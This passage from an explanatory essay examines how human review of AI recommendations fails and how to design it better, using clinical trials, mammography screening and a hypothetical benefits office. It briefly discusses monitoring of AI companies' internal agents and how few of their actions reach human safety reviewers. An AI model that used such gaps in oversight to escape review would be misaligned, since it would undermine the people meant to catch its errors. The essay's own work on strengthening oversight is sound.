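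The physicians' final accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who decided before seeing the AI's output scored 52%, little better than chance, while those who saw the output first scored 65%.

Poor first answers do not explain this, because the physicians' first answers showed no clear decline over the four blocks and were more accurate than their final answers in the last block. Every recommendation in that block was wrong, so anyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI, because their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly.

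The 13-point gap in the last block is weaker evidence against deciding first than it looks. It could be chance, because each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, making the gap only about 1.75 times its standard error. A hospital's AI would also probably fail less suddenly and less completely than the trial's AI did. Still, the trial found no overall benefit from deciding first.

The order made little difference with a more reliable AI either. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 clinicians written cases based on real patients and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians who used the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before consulting it and 82% afterwards. This 3-point gap could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI first scored about 9 points higher.

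The AI's second opinion may also have been less independent than it seemed. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced the AI's analysis, even though it was instructed to work independently. An office that asks caseworkers to decide first should therefore keep their decisions from the software until it has made its own recommendation.

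*AI Watchdog* cites another failure, a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke offer a possible explanation in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* They argue that even people who decide first still receive a finished answer from the AI and have to work backwards to make sense of it. They discuss software that presents evidence for and against each outcome without recommending one. In the benefits office, the screen might show "claim form: £2,400; payslip: £1,400" and leave the conclusion to the caseworker. Their paper is an argument and does not test such a screen.

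Deciding first may also take longer and make reviewers less happy with the system. In Everett and colleagues' trial, it took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, about 9% more, though that difference could also be due to chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. In Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher's study of 19 veterinary radiologists, *Who Goes First?* (2022), those who first made a provisional decision rated the AI's advice as less useful.

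Even so, the first answers are worth recording. If physicians working alone are right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree with it on 26% of cases. If the AI is always wrong, they will disagree on 80%. A supervisor who compared first answers with recommendations could notice that jump within a few dozen cases, even if no individual physician did. A hospital could also send each disagreement to a second physician who sees neither answer, instead of asking the first to reconsider. Schlicker and colleagues did not test either arrangement, but both use a correct first answer that the physician might otherwise abandon.

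### Giving more attention to doubtful cases

A *deferral rule* determines which cases software may handle alone, or with a light human check, and which it must pass to a person. It usually depends on a threshold. For example, the software might pass a claim to a person if it estimates less than a 95% chance that its recommendation is right.

The benefits office has good reason to treat its 1,000 recommended refusals unequally. In the earlier example, 150 of the 200 errors are among the 250 seasonal workers. Suppose again that the caseworker corrects half of the wrong refusals and wrongly reverses a tenth of the right ones:

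| Files reviewed | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 seasonal workers | 75 | 10 | 65 |
| 750 other claimants | 25 | 70 | −45 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Reviewing only the seasonal workers would take a quarter of the time and more than triple the net gain, but it would leave 25 more people without money they qualify for. If a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a wrong payment, reviewing the other 750 files is barely worthwhile, since the 25 corrections would count as 75 and the review would add 70 new errors. A lighter check of those files might be a sensible compromise.

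The best evidence for giving riskier cases more human review comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists traditionally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either that system or screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images, and two read the higher-risk ones. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

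*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which cover *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes.

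| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with a rate anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher with AI. That was enough for the trial, which aimed to show that the rate would be no more than 20% higher.

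The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer, but most of it comes from the additional cancers that screening found, not from a large drop in the number it missed. Based on the figures, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 93, finding 340 would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of the additional cancers might not have become apparent within two years if screening had not found them.

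The trial both sorted the images and marked suspicious areas, so it can't show how much each contributed to the benefit. A radiologist still read every image, so the results support using one reader instead of two for low-risk images, but they don't support an office paying 9,000 claims that no one has read.

Results were less favourable when the AI gave the first opinion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists acted as second readers of images from 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer, after either an AI or another radiologist had read them. The second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong opinion if it came from the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers did, and the second readers' extra scepticism did not make up for this. At the cancer rate of ordinary screening, 20.8% of women would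 have been recalled for more tests with the AI reading first, compared with 16.8% with a radiologist reading first.

A deferral rule works only if the software's confidence score is low when its decision is likely to be wrong. The software may give a high score to a refusal based on the wrong earnings, in which case the rule will not pass the claim to a caseworker.

Raising a threshold can also leave people with errors that are harder to find. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied people checking face recognition matches. At the strictest setting, where the software wrongly matches about one in 100,000 pairs of different people, reviewers detected false matches at less than half the rate they did at looser settings. The false matches that remain are probably between people who look very alike.

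The threshold also has to suit the number of reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* gives the example of an incident that produces 5,000 alerts for staff who normally review about 50 a week. At that rate they would need nearly two years to review them all, although they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An office can measure how many errors its caseworker catches by planting some. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see how often screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results are withheld from them, alongside samples from real patients. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites both as precedents for testing the people who oversee AI.

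Anthropic did something similar when it showed hired testers a dangerous command. But according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, nobody has published such a test of the staff who review suspicious activity by AI companies' internal agents. The paper estimates that less than 0.01% of that activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers.

The benefits office could create fictitious claims that plainly qualify, attach a recommendation to refuse, and mix them with real ones. No claimant would lose money if the caseworker wrongly refused a fictitious claim. If the caseworker caught 30 of 50 wrong recommendations, the office would estimate a detection rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. With only 20 planted claims, catching 12 would give the same estimate, with a range of about 36% to 81%. A small test can identify a reviewer who catches almost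 nothing, but it can't fairly rank two competent ones.

The score also depends on which errors the office plants. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The test involved no human reviewers, and Litvak does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. But an office could well make its own test too easy by planting only wrong figures and never removing a payslip.

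People may also look harder if they suspect a test, so they could catch a larger share of errors than they usually do. A caseworker who expects punishment for missing a planted error has a reason to override any decision that seems slightly doubtful, so the office should also count how many correct refusals the caseworker overturns. It should use the results to improve how reviews are done before using them to evaluate caseworkers.

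Neely (2026) argues in *A human in the loop is not a control* that an organisation has no human in the loop if it can't show its reviewers catching errors. That is wrong by Baum and Laux's definition, since a clerk who catches nothing can still be a gate. But it is reasonable to expect evidence of caught errors from anyone who presents the clerk as a safeguard.

### Making disagreement as easy as agreement

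The Home Office's IPIC tool requires officials to give an explanation only when they reject its recommendation. An office could avoid this imbalance by requiring no explanations, but designers would then lose information about the software's faults. It could instead ask for a short reason whether officials accept or reject a recommendation. For 800 confirmed refusals a year, at 30 seconds each, this would take less than seven hours.

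A reviewer's written reason is more useful when it cites specific evidence. A reviewer can type "agree" without thinking, but it is hard to write "payslip, £1,400" without opening the payslip. The specific entry also gives an auditor something to check.

Gaube and colleagues list obstacles to oversight, including productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. A simpler form does not remove that obstacle, so any quota would also have to allow time for careful overrides.

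Managers can also discourage disagreement if they use the records to investigate every override but no confirmations, because agreeing with the software becomes the safer choice. Some staff in Allegheny County felt similar pressure. An audit of 25 overrides and 25 confirmations would treat both choices alike and could find errors in both.

The evidence for making overrides easier comes mainly from systems in which disagreement was difficult, such as IPIC and the Polish profiling tool. These cases show how a design can discourage overrides, but not how many good overrides a better design would produce. Easier overrides can also do harm, as they did in Sele and Chugunova's forecasting experiment.

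### An independent check across cases

Reviewers who see one case at a time can't easily notice that a system is failing, as the heart-sound trial showed. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend layers of oversight much like those Baum and Laux propose: *real-time* for single cases, *systemic* for patterns, and *compliance* for rules and contracts. Either of the last two can lead to retraining the AI.

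A small sample is sometimes enough for systemic oversight. Suppose the benefits office's caseworker confirms nearly every refusal, and the office carries out the random recheck of 50 described earlier. About 12 will concern seasonal workers, and seven or so of those will be wrong, compared with only two or three of the other 38. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, so the office would know to look next at seasonal workers' cases.

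The check has to be independent in practice. Baum and Laux warn that one person can be both a necessary part of a decision and its overseer, which they treat as a problem that designers must address. A caseworker who rechecks their own refusals may repeat the reasoning that led to them.

Adding people can also dilute responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found that each of two official overseers might leave the work to the other. The benefits office could reduce that risk by naming one person who must act on a pattern and setting a deadline. Even then, the check comes too late for claimants already refused, unless the office reopens their cases.

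Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers use monitoring tools to look for malfunctions, since physicians treat patients under time pressure. Their trial supports their account of the problem, but it did not test monitoring tools as a solution.

### Telling people what the human did

A refusal letter could replace "a caseworker has reviewed your claim" with "Our software recommended refusal. A caseworker read your claim form and payslip, but not the hospital letter, and confirmed the refusal." The claimant would then know what to raise in an appeal.

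Such a letter may also change how the office works. To write it truthfully, the office has to record what its caseworkers read, and a manager who sees "read no documents" on hundreds of letters has a reason to change the schedule. The sentence about what the caseworker read should come from the computer's log where possible, since a standard paragraph would soon become as uninformative as the old one.

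The office would probably face more appeals, and some claimants would be upset to learn how little anyone had read. Caseworkers might also open documents just so the letter could list them. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's fairness ratings do not show whether honest letters help refused claimants get their money.

### Redesigning the benefits office

In the benefits office, it is hard for the caseworker to decide before knowing the system's recommendation, because only recommended refusals reach the caseworker. Mixing in some of the 9,000 payments would help to hide the recommendation and would also provide the first evidence of how many payments are wrong.

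The office would begin with the independent recheck, since it needs to know which claims are doubtful before it can give them more time. After that, a year's work might look like this:

| Task | Files | Minutes per file | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide seasonal workers' claims from the documents, without seeing the recommended refusals | 250 | 30 | 125 |
| Compare the software's figures with the documents for other refusals | 750 | 10 | 125 |
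| Decide a random sample of paid claims in the same way as the seasonal workers' | 300 | 30 | 150 |
| Decide planted claims | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| Have a second caseworker decide disputed files | About 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Have an independent person recheck refusals | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| Total | | | 500 |

The 250 seasonal workers' claims and 50 planted claims would arrive mixed with the 300 payments, so the caseworker could not assume that the software had recommended refusal. Seasonal workers would still stand out, so the office could include extra payments to seasonal workers in the sample and give them less weight when estimating the error rate for all payments. It would pay the sampled claims on time and check them afterwards.

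If six of the 300 sampled payments were wrong, the office would estimate about 180 wrong payments among the 9,000, with a plausible range of roughly 70 to 390. If none were wrong, it could be fairly confident that the total was below about 90. Either result would be more useful than the override rate, which gives no information about payments.

The plan takes as long as giving every recommended refusal a half-hour check. That simpler plan might catch more of the 50 errors among the other 750 claimants, because ten minutes may be too short to find them. But it would not measure wrong payments or the caseworker's own detection rate. The new plan should also take less time once the office has confirmed the problem with seasonal workers, because the office can then have the software repaired and spend most of those 125 hours elsewhere.

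Of the six remedies, only giving doubtful cases extra attention is supported by a large field trial among the studies described above, and that trial was in mammography. The evidence on having reviewers decide first comes from experiments and is mixed. Experience in airports and laboratories shows that planting errors is practical, but not that it improves decisions about benefits. The case for easier disagreement, independent checks and fuller letters rests mostly on reasoning and on failures elsewhere, though there may be field trials that would strengthen or weaken it.

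The benefits office could test the letters itself at little cost. For six months, it could send the detailed version to a random half of refused claimants and the usual one to the rest, then compare how many people in each group appealed successfully.
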